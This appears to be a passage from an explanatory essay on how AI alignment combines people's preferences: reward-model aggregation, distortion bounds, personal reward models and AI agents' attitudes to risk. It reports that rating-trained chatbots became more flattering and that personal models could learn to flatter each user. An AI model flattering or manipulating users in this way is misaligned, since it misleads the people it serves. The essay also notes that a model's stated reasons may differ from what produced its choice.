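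But the models were told only the user's country. A surgeon in Nairobi may earn more than a student in Zurich, and a patient in pain suffers through the extra hour whatever they earn. The argument from wages also gives only the lowest offer Amina should accept. If the clinic would pay anyone $20 to move an appointment, an assistant that settles for $4 has cost her $16, and one that did this for millions of users would move money from people in poor countries to the businesses they deal with. The hospital score that used spending to measure need had a similar fault.

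Income doesn't explain all of the differences either. DeepSeek and GLM priced time below what economic output per person would predict in every South American country that He and colleagues could compare, and above it in most countries in Oceania. The researchers decline to say which pattern would be fair. An assistant could avoid much of the problem by asking users what their time is worth to them.

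The two kinds of valuation also rank richer and poorer places differently. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States, while these newer models mostly put a lower price on time in poorer regions. These results come from different models, so they don't show that any one model is inconsistent. Still, they are a reason not to infer from either result that a model values people of some nationalities more.

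### What people choose

If nobody chose GPT-4o's ordering, developers need another standard for correcting it. Mazeika and colleagues suggested a citizens' assembly and tried a simulated one, in which a Llama model simulated six people per question, using profiles drawn from the United States census. They trained a smaller model on the votes, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. This shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences fairly easily. But a single model simulated all the voters, who were based on Americans and included nobody from Pakistan or Japan.

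In 2016, researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whom the car should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*, which drew on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

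The strongest preferences nearly everywhere were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad groups. An Eastern group that included Japan and China had a much weaker preference for the young. A Southern group with many Latin American countries had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. People from countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

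People evidently don't weigh all lives equally either, at least when they have to choose on a website. But the characters in the experiment had no nationality, so it provides no human figure to compare with GPT-4o's. For example, it shows how visitors from Japan treat an old man, but not how they would treat a Pakistani.

There are also good reasons not to use the Moral Machine's average as a target. The visitors were volunteers with internet access, and most of those who described themselves were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. They had to choose who would die, just as GPT-4o had to choose "A" or "B". In a later study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally, and most did so for features such as sex and social status. A common preference may also be a bad rule. If people in unequal countries are more willing to sacrifice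 a homeless person to save an executive, inequality may be the cause, and few people would want a car to act on that preference.

A simple average of answers about nationality could also favour the country with the most volunteers. Suppose that 70 of 100 volunteers come from country A and 30 from country B, and everyone would rather save a compatriot. Seventy per cent of the answers would then favour A, and a model trained on them would learn that lives in A are worth more, only because more of the volunteers live there.

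## Combining many people's ratings into one reward

The volunteers from country A would prevail because there are more of them, and ordinary reward models have a similar weakness. Developers pool comparisons from many raters and fit one Bradley-Terry model to them all, as if one person had made every choice and occasionally slipped. The model gives each answer a single score even when raters disagree because they want different things. The fitting procedure therefore determines how the disagreement is resolved, using a rule that few developers deliberately chose.

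### The voting rule in the formula

That rule is essentially the one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn rivals, each judged by a randomly drawn rater. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by this score. Fitting the model adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so the rewards rank the answers by their actual share of wins.

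Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This is often sensible, though critics say it rewards blandness. Its results also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, so the blunt one gets the higher reward. The developer then adds a wordier version of the tactful answer, which every rater ranks just below the original. The tactful answer still loses to the blunt one by 45 to 55, but it beats the wordier version by 100 to 0. It now wins 72.5% of its comparisons and the blunt answer wins 55%, so their order reverses even though no rater has changed their mind.

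Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to an answer when many others are similar to it, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each answer. A real reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Researchers have proved that some models of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

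### Strong and weak preferences

Counting wins ignores how much each rater cares, except through their mistakes. Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about medicines briefly (A) or with a full list of drug interactions (B). Sixty per cent of raters take few medicines and value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% take several, and value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, so B is much better overall. Which one gets the higher reward depends on β, the reliability of the raters' choices:

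| β | The 60% pick A | The 40% pick A | A's share of all comparisons | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | almost never | 44% | B |
| 50 | 99% | almost never | 60% | A |

The majority hardly care which answer they get, so at β = 10 they pick B about a quarter of the time. The minority care a great deal and almost never pick A by mistake. The majority's mistakes therefore show that their preference is weak. At β = 50 both groups choose consistently, so a preference of 0.1 counts as much as a preference of 1. The winning answer changes from B to A at a β of about 16, and above that point more reliable raters give the chatbot's users a worse result.

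Developers often remove this information on purpose. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects replace the raters' individual votes on a pair with the majority's choice and treat the minority's votes as noise.

Mistakes show how strongly people prefer one option to another only if people make more of them when less is at stake, as the kidney surveys suggested they do. But a tired rater who clicks at random is as likely to make a mistake on an important comparison as on a trivial one.

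### How much users can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad such results can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. In the medicine example at β = 50, the ratio is 0.70 to 0.36, or about 1.9, but other groups of raters could make it higher.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own. If each rater gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

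(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. A method can miss the best answer even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 10, and 32% of raters value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 68% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks its favourite, and the second group picks it by mistake 27% of the time, so it wins about half its comparisons. Every other pair is an even split too. Nothing in the results distinguishes the favourite, although its average utility is 0.32 and that of every other answer is 0.07.

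A second comparison from each rater could help, because someone who picks the same answer twice probably belongs to the 32%. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. This only works if the developer records which answers came from the same person. The time a rater takes to choose can also help indicate how strongly they feel.

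Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which does without a single score. Developers look for a chatbot whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any permitted rival. If the majority prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the result is a mixture of the three. The bounds on distortion for large β are:

| Method | Any answer allowed | Chatbot must stay close to the pretrained model |
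|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee possible with one comparison per rater. But it would not help in the medicine example at β = 50, because A wins 60% of the comparisons, so Nash learning would also choose A.

These are worst cases, and they depend heavily on β. A rater who picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99% of the time has a β of about 4.6, which gives a Nash bound of 2.3. Leaderboards such as LMArena rank chatbots by fitting the same kind of model to users' votes, so there too the top chatbot could be much less useful to the average user than one below it.

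### Why staying close to the pretrained model can hurt

The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can force RLHF to choose between answers that the reward model has ranked badly.

Suppose a chatbot can explain a topic in full, summarise it, or summarise it in verse. Of every 1,000 raters, 999 value the full explanation at 1, the summary at 0.1 and the verse at 0. The other rater values the verse at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons include the full explanation. With β = 10, the verse beats the full explanation about 10 times in 10,000, while the summary beats it about 6 times. The verse therefore gets a higher reward than the summary because of one rater in 1,000.

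This would do no harm if the chatbot could give the full explanation, which has the highest reward. But suppose the pretrained model almost never writes one, and produces summaries and verse equally often. The penalty then keeps full explanations rare, and RLHF moves the chatbot towards verse. The average utility is about 0.001, whereas summaries would have given 0.1. Raters comparing a summary with verse would pick the summary 73% of the time, but the data contain hardly any such comparisons. Nash learning uses this direct preference and chooses the summary.

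### The reply

The 2026 paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compared and the answers the pretrained model tends to give. The earlier paper had left open what happens when the two sets of answers match. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers.

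The reply analyses RLHF with clipping, which limits how extreme the rewards can be. For typical penalty settings, it finds a distortion of about β·B, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the pretrained model produces it. If these frequencies differ by a factor of at most 1,000, B is about 7, and for a factor of a million it is about 14. When the frequencies match, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, so RLHF does as well as any method can, apart from a constant factor. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

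This is a strong answer to the verse example, where the mismatch was enormous. It also suggests a practical remedy, to have raters compare answers from the model the developer is about to train. But developers and researchers often reuse old comparisons. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on ratings that people had given to 21 other models in 2023.

The reply doesn't change the result in the medicine example. A would still win 60% of the comparisons at β = 50 if the pretrained model produced both answers equally often. The bounds also assume clipping, so they don't apply when developers leave rewards unlimited. And average utility can be high even when some people get very bad results, but neither paper proposes a way to prevent this.

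### Whether ratings express preferences

All these results assume that raters have preferences to combine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not reflect any stable preference. Survey researchers have found the same of political opinions since the 1960s. People often answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

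In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

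These two cases call for different treatment. Nobody has much reason to prefer one greeting to another, so the first rater's scores probably contain no information about values. The second rater may have seen the answer as fair on one day and evasive on another, and both are real considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which someone had rated exactly the same exchange inconsistently, putting 25 in the first category and 14 in the second. They chose these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the split doesn't show how common either problem is among ratings in general.

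In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0. Among pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, although this figure comes from only three pairs.

Random inconsistency does limited damage, because a Bradley-Terry model can treat a rater who picks at random as indifferent. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

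This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who see harm in almost everything. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also make a more modest suggestion, which is to repeat a few questions and check the answers. This takes little extra work and would at least reveal where the ratings are unreliable, but it would not catch raters who consistently understand "helpful" in different ways.

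Raters may also have stable views that a comparison can't record. For *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three answers to a question was acceptable, with three people judging each question. At least two of the three accepted more than one answer to 79% of the 107 questions. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A rater who has to choose between the two dates can't indicate that both are reasonable.

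The 79% figure shows that people accept many answers, but not that their disagreements follow cultural lines. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of a cultural divide. RLHF doesn't have to discard the runner-up, since answers with nearly equal rewards roughly keep their starting probabilities. The runner-up is more likely to be lost when developers keep only the majority's verdict or weaken the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

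### What the remedies would do for the same people

When the differences between raters are real and stable, there are several alternatives to a single pooled reward. The medicine example shows how much they differ:

| Approach | The 60% get | The 40% get | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF at β = 50: always A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Highest average: always B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Best result for the worst-off group: A 45% of the time, B 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
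| Each group gets its own favourite | 0.60 | 1 | 0.76 |

### Separate rewards for groups

Giving each group its favourite is best here if the chatbot can tell which group a user belongs to. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF From Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate reward models could make this possible. They simulated 60 raters, of whom a third liked concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. They tried to recover the groups by running a clustering program on the raters' choices, then trained one reward model per cluster.

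A single reward model predicted 46.9% of the choices correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The separate models predicted 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The improvement is large, but the researchers built the three groups into the data, and the clustering still recovered them only partly. Real people rarely fall into such distinct groups, since the same person may want concise answers about cooking and detailed ones about a diagnosis.

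The main objection is that someone has to decide which differences define a group. Grouping raters by country would hide the difference between people who take many medicines and people who take few. The researchers predicted choices but did not train a chatbot, so they didn't have to decide which reward to use for a new user or for a decision that affects several groups at once.

### Protecting the worst-off group

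If everyone has to share one chatbot, developers can train it to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. A method called MaxMin-RLHF does this by learning a reward for each group and maximising the lowest one. It tends to fail when the group that needs protection is small, because it learns that group's reward only from the group's own few comparisons.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) demonstrated this with film reviews, where a majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the raters before the method served it roughly as well as the majority. The paper's own method learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and uses each group's comparisons only to estimate how much that group values each shared trait. In the paper's tests, this raised the share of comparisons won by up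 to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. The new method should help most when the minority wants the same things as the majority in different proportions, and less when the minority values something that nobody else does.

Other methods adjust the weights during training. A survey, *RLHF* (2025), describes one that keeps adding weight to whichever group the chatbot currently serves worst. On one fairness test, the method narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by 34% without lowering the average share of comparisons won.

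A more basic problem is that protecting the worst-off can harm others far more than it helps the worst-off. In the medicine example, moving from "always B" to the mixture raises the 60% from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the 40% from 1 to 0.55. People who need to know about drug interactions would not be told about them almost half the time, so that others could have slightly shorter answers.

Comparisons alone can't identify the worst-off group. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards would fit its choices equally well but make that group look well off, and MaxMin-RLHF would then protect a different group. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group.

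In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure a person's welfare by how much better or worse off they are than if the system picked between the options by tossing a coin. They estimated the preferences of each of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, and calculated how well different methods would serve them. Both pooled RLHF and maximising average welfare left some people worse off than the coin toss would have.

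They also proved that, under their assumptions, each person's expected welfare is the same with pooled RLHF as it would be if the system picked a random rater for each request and copied that rater's choice. Someone who supplies twice as many comparisons therefore has twice the influence.

Their remedy is a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, which in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise be below it. This protected everyone in the data, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard to satisfy without lowering others' welfare. In the medicine example, a floor at the level of the coin toss would allow only the coin toss, with an average of 0.53, because any improvement for one group harms the other. Floors are more useful across many kinds of request, where a gain on one can make up for a loss on another.

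Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floors. They point out that pooled RLHF already distributes harm and that whoever recruits the raters already determines how much each person's preferences count, so floors only make the choice more visible.

### A model for each person

Personal models extend the idea of separate rewards to each individual. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that an average reward describes a user who does not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will suit the 40% badly. When people differ only in the style they prefer, a model can give each person that style without harming anyone else.

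Learning what each person likes is difficult because there is very little data on each one. People in PRISM gave about 20 comparisons each on average. *EXACT* (2026) reports that separate reward models for ten of these people predicted between 50% and 59% of their choices, depending on the base model, when guessing would get 50%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested giving the reward model a written summary of each user's preferences. With small models, this method scored between 51% and 59% on three tests. Larger models do better, but not reliably. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% in every area, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat one from the same family with 20 billion.

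Low accuracy could mean that the methods are poor, that 20 comparisons are too few, or that people are inconsistent. Inconsistency would limit any method, because no personal model can predict whether someone will next rate the same greeting 10 or 100.

The best evidence on whether personalized models satisfy people comes from Kirk and colleagues, who invited PRISM's participants back two years later. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, another had instructions based on the person's profile, a third was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the fourth was trained on both the pooled ratings and the person's own.

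People preferred both trained chatbots to the other two, but personal training was only marginally better than pooled training, so ratings from a diverse group provided most of the benefit. The ratings were two years old, though, and personal training might have done better with recent ones. Many studies of personal models use simulated users instead of real people. When Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, GPT-4o got the overall ranking of the chatbots roughly right but predicted individual judgments poorly.

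Training on ratings also made both chatbots more flattering, wordier and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded this in conversations that lasted a few minutes. A personal model could learn which kind of flattery works best on each user, and a high rating would then be a sign that the flattery had worked. In surveys, participants were more comfortable with systems that ask for their preferences than with those that infer them from their chats or demographic details. Asking would also let people say that they want to be told when they are wrong.

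Gârbacea accepts that personalised models could trap people in their existing opinions or manipulate them, and proposes personalisation within limits that apply to everyone. Personalisation seems right for tone and length, but the limits must be shared because a refusal to help with a weapon, for example, protects people other than the user. Developers would still have to combine conflicting judgments to set these limits, where people's disagreements matter most.

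## AI agents that take risks for other people

An AI agent that books flights, trades shares or drives a car has to act while the outcome is uncertain. Even if it has a good estimate of the odds, perhaps from past records like those behind risk scores, and an exact account of what its user wants, it still needs a rule for how much risk to take.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates different attitudes to risk with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both think a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations is more than twice as good as a mediocre one that does, and both put their chance of getting a table at the fashionable one at 50%. Nate tries his luck there, and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would have no reason to treat them differently.

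### The same odds, different choices

Economists often explain caution by saying that each extra pound is worth less than the one before. Someone who takes a guaranteed £100 over an even chance of £300 may have less use for the last £200 than for the first £100. On this view, two people who choose differently must value the outcomes differently. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that this view cannot explain. The last two columns of the table use an assumed utility of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

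| Bet | Chances | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| B | 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million, 1% nothing | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| C | 11% $1 million, 89% nothing | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| D | 10% $5 million, 90% nothing | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. But moving from A to B means swapping an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and moving from C to D is the same swap. Anyone who maximises expected utility must accept both swaps or refuse both, whatever the money is worth to them.

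The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility to make room for such preferences. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

The utilities are ordered from worst to best, starting with u₁, and p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25, and the person is cautious. The table uses this second function. Bet B, for example, has a value of 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or 0.990, just below A, while D still ranks above C.

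Suppose Kate can choose between a sure 3 and a coin flip that gives her either 10 or −1, all in units of utility. The flip is worth 4.5 on average, but Kate squares the probability of getting the 10. This makes the flip's risk-weighted value −1 + 0.5² × 11, or 1.75, so she takes the 3. Squaring probabilities in this way is the same as valuing a gamble by the average of the worse of two independent tries.

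Defenders of expected utility reply that anyone who departs from it breaks some reasonable rule of consistency, or ends up worse off in the long run. The long-run argument is stronger for software than for Kate, because software makes the same kind of choice over and over.

### Whom the agent stands in for

An artificial agent decides on someone's behalf, but it is often unclear whose. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent might stand in for its user, for whoever would have made the decision before, or for a designer or regulator who settles how thousands of agents will behave.

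In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who must choose in advance for 100 such emergencies can expect to save 150 people by always taking the gamble, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 that the certain rescues would save.

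Kate's choice changes in the same way when someone has to make it many times, provided that the flips are independent:

| Number of choices | Total from always taking the 3 | Average total from always flipping | Chance that flipping does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 30 | 45 | 17% |
| 100 | 300 | 450 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 | practically zero |

One flip has a standard deviation of 5.5, so the total of 1,000 flips has a standard deviation of 5.5 × √1,000, or about 174. A total of 3,000 is more than eight standard deviations below the average. Applying Kate's own risk function to the total for all 1,000 flips gives about 4,400, far above 3,000, so the designer can prefer the flips without being bolder than Kate.

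Thoma concludes that an agent standing in for its user should share the user's caution, while one standing in for a designer should be risk neutral. Engineers usually program or train agents to maximise the expected value of some objective. This adopts the designer's perspective, though few engineers present it as a moral choice. Researchers who crowd-source answers to driving dilemmas adopt the user's perspective, since they ask what one car should do. Thoma adds that those dilemmas involve no uncertainty.

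If agents copy their users' caution, the overall result will almost certainly be worse. If they follow the designer's calculation, they will make choices that many users would reject even after careful thought, and companies or governments will control decisions that people used to make for themselves. Thoma also thinks this conflict between users' caution and designers' calculations makes it harder to assign blame. It seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a gamble that makes sense only across thousands of cases, or a designer for the extra deaths that users' caution causes. She leaves the choice open and suggests it may depend on context.

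### What the total leaves out

If 1,000 users each face Kate's choice once, about 500 of them will get 10 and the other 500 will lose 1, when everyone could have had 3. The losers receive none of the 4,500 total. If the users pooled their winnings, each would get about 4.5, give or take 0.17, and even a very cautious person should agree to that. Pooling is possible for a pension fund, which handles money, but not for a nursing robot, because patients can't pool their health.

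A single user may also face a long series of gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but would be more willing to accept 100 of them, where the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. Even as Kate's faithful proxy, an assistant that makes hundreds of small bookings for her could reasonably take risks that she would refuse one at a time. The argument from averages depends less on who designed the agent than on how many of the gambles the same person faces.

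In the rescue case, the coordinator is cautious but other people are in danger. Suppose four people know that one of them will be at the first accident and three at the second, but not who will be where. Each has a 25% chance of rescue if the centre plays safe and 37.5% if it gambles. The coordinator's wish to be sure of saving somebody does not help them. Risk neutrality is therefore easier to justify here than with Kate's money, where she bears the risk she dislikes.

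This defence fails when a policy moves danger from one group to another. In Thoma's second case, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Across 100,000 such incidents, staying would kill about 300 people and changing about 200. The lower death toll is a strong reason to change lanes, but the people in the other cars would have been safe if the car had stayed in its lane, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk. The owner's attitude to risk doesn't give the owner the right to endanger them either, so a proxy that faithfully copied a reckless driver would be even worse.

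The gains and losses average out this reliably only if the flips are independent. Trading agents that run the same software may all react to the same news. If all 1,000 flips come out the same way, the total is either 10,000 or −1,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair would raise the standard deviation of the total from 174 to about 1,750, and 3,000 would then be less than one standard deviation below the average. A designer can cause a failure on this scale but a single user can't, so the designer has a reason to be more cautious than the user.

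### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build agents. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk and acts as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude set by its developer, and users choose from a small menu, much as employees choose a retirement fund. Someone can choose between a conservative and an aggressive portfolio by comparing their gains and losses, without knowing what a risk function is. In illustrative figures from the broker Charles Schwab for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a largest loss along the way of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%.

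Which model suits a task depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose your financial adviser stakes your savings on a wild bet and wins. You have no complaint if you care only about the money, but you do if you mind having your savings gambled at all. An assistant that writes emails in your name should probably behave like you, but an investment tool may serve you better by not copying you, since people who avoid every short-term loss usually have much less at retirement.

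Developers have duties under either model. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a reckless driver, who knows that the brakes are bad, with a negligent one, who has never had them checked. To avoid negligence, a developer should test different risk settings before release and publish the results, such as how many flights an AI travel agent's users missed and how long they waited in airports. To avoid recklessness, it should refuse to offer some settings, even to users who want them, such as one that would have an agent put a client's savings into lottery tickets.

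A developer also can't meet these duties by asking a person to approve everything at the last second. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars warned its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged only the supervisor.

When an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, Buchak thinks it should assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing out on a gain can be as bad as suffering a loss, so a client can also have a complaint against an adviser who is too cautious. A developer that always prefers to err on the side of caution is applying its own attitude to risk. The objection is convincing for investments,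 but less so for seatbelts, because a late passenger loses far less than an injured one.

### Learning how much risk someone will take

An AI agent acting for a user has to find out the user's attitude to risk. It can watch what the user does, ask the user to describe their attitude, or offer pairs of gambles and fit a model to the answers. For example, a travel assistant might offer a choice between two trips, one with a long layover and a total time of 14 or 16 hours, and one with a short layover and a total time of 8 or 20 hours. It would then adjust the odds until the user switches choices.

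The usual noisily rational choice model does not include a risk function. Suppose Kate takes a sure 3 over an even chance of 10 or −1. A machine that uses this model and has been given the correct values of 3 and −1 will tend to infer that the 10 is worth less than 7 to her. A machine that allows for a risk function can keep the 10 at its full value and infer that Kate treats an even chance of getting it as if it were below about 36%. Both explanations fit her choice, but the first machine will undervalue the 10 even when it could get it for her with certainty. Distinguishing the two explanations requires choices like Allais's, which offer the same swap while the rest of the gamble varies.

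People's answers also vary with the method. In experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery ten times, and the riskier one gradually improved. A risk-neutral person would pick the safer lottery four times and then switch. Depending on the condition, 56% to 81% of participants were more cautious than that. Participants were more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices, and raising the stakes increased their caution only when the money was real. Holt and Laury concluded that people can't imagine how they would behave when a lot is at stake.

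People's choices about risk also depend on how the options are described. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the description gave the number of people saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it gave the number of deaths in the same two programmes, 78% preferred the gamble. Different methods of measuring caution even rank people differently, so a developer can't correct the measurements by adding a constant to everyone's score.

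Records of real behaviour avoid some of these problems but have others. A trading app's records may not show which other shares a user considered, and a user who always leaves too late for the airport may want an assistant that plans to leave earlier. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore favour a cruder measure, which is to ask people about their general attitude to risk. A survey of 22,000 people in Germany found that asking how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, measured this attitude fairly reliably. One common factor explained about 60% of the variation across areas such as driving, health and careers.

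They suggest using the answer to place each user in one of five classes, then adjusting separately for each kind of decision. For an international flight, users in the most cautious class would arrive six hours early and those in the boldest class one hour early. The classes are rough, but users can see which one they are in and ask for another. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools over proxies, partly because finer measurements are so unreliable.

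### How language models handle risk

If a user gives no instructions about risk, an agent built on a language model follows the model's existing tendency to take or avoid risks. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in nine models by offering each a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth ten tokens on average. The tokens had no value outside the game. The table gives the sure amount at which some of the models switched away from the gamble. A risk-neutral model switches between 9 and 10, so about 9.5 is neutral and lower figures mean more caution.

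| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |

Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no meaningful difference, although the researchers had asked them to estimate what the person would prefer. Since most people are risk averse, these four look like poor proxies for users, at least until they have more information about the user.

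OpenAI's models have moved towards risk neutrality over time. In a similar test, the switching point was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. Early models were closer to neutral when they could reason before answering, and when they saw all the sure amounts together, which supports this explanation. Calculation would also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's answers hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question, while Opus 5's often shifted by about a token.

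However, tests with small sums can mislead. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to 24%. A fund manager who tested a model on a small account would see it take more risks than it later would with the whole fund.

The models differed more in realistic stories. Most stayed close to neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of 13 stories. For a teachers' pension fund, it chose a steady return of about 6% over an even chance of 12% or 2%, arguing that a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them. In another story, it chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over an even chance of 80 or 10, explaining that it should not maximise its independence. Neither choice necessarily shows a dislike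 of risk. A model may value each additional gain in returns less than the last, and it may not regard more independence as good at all. Its explanation may also differ from what produced its choice.

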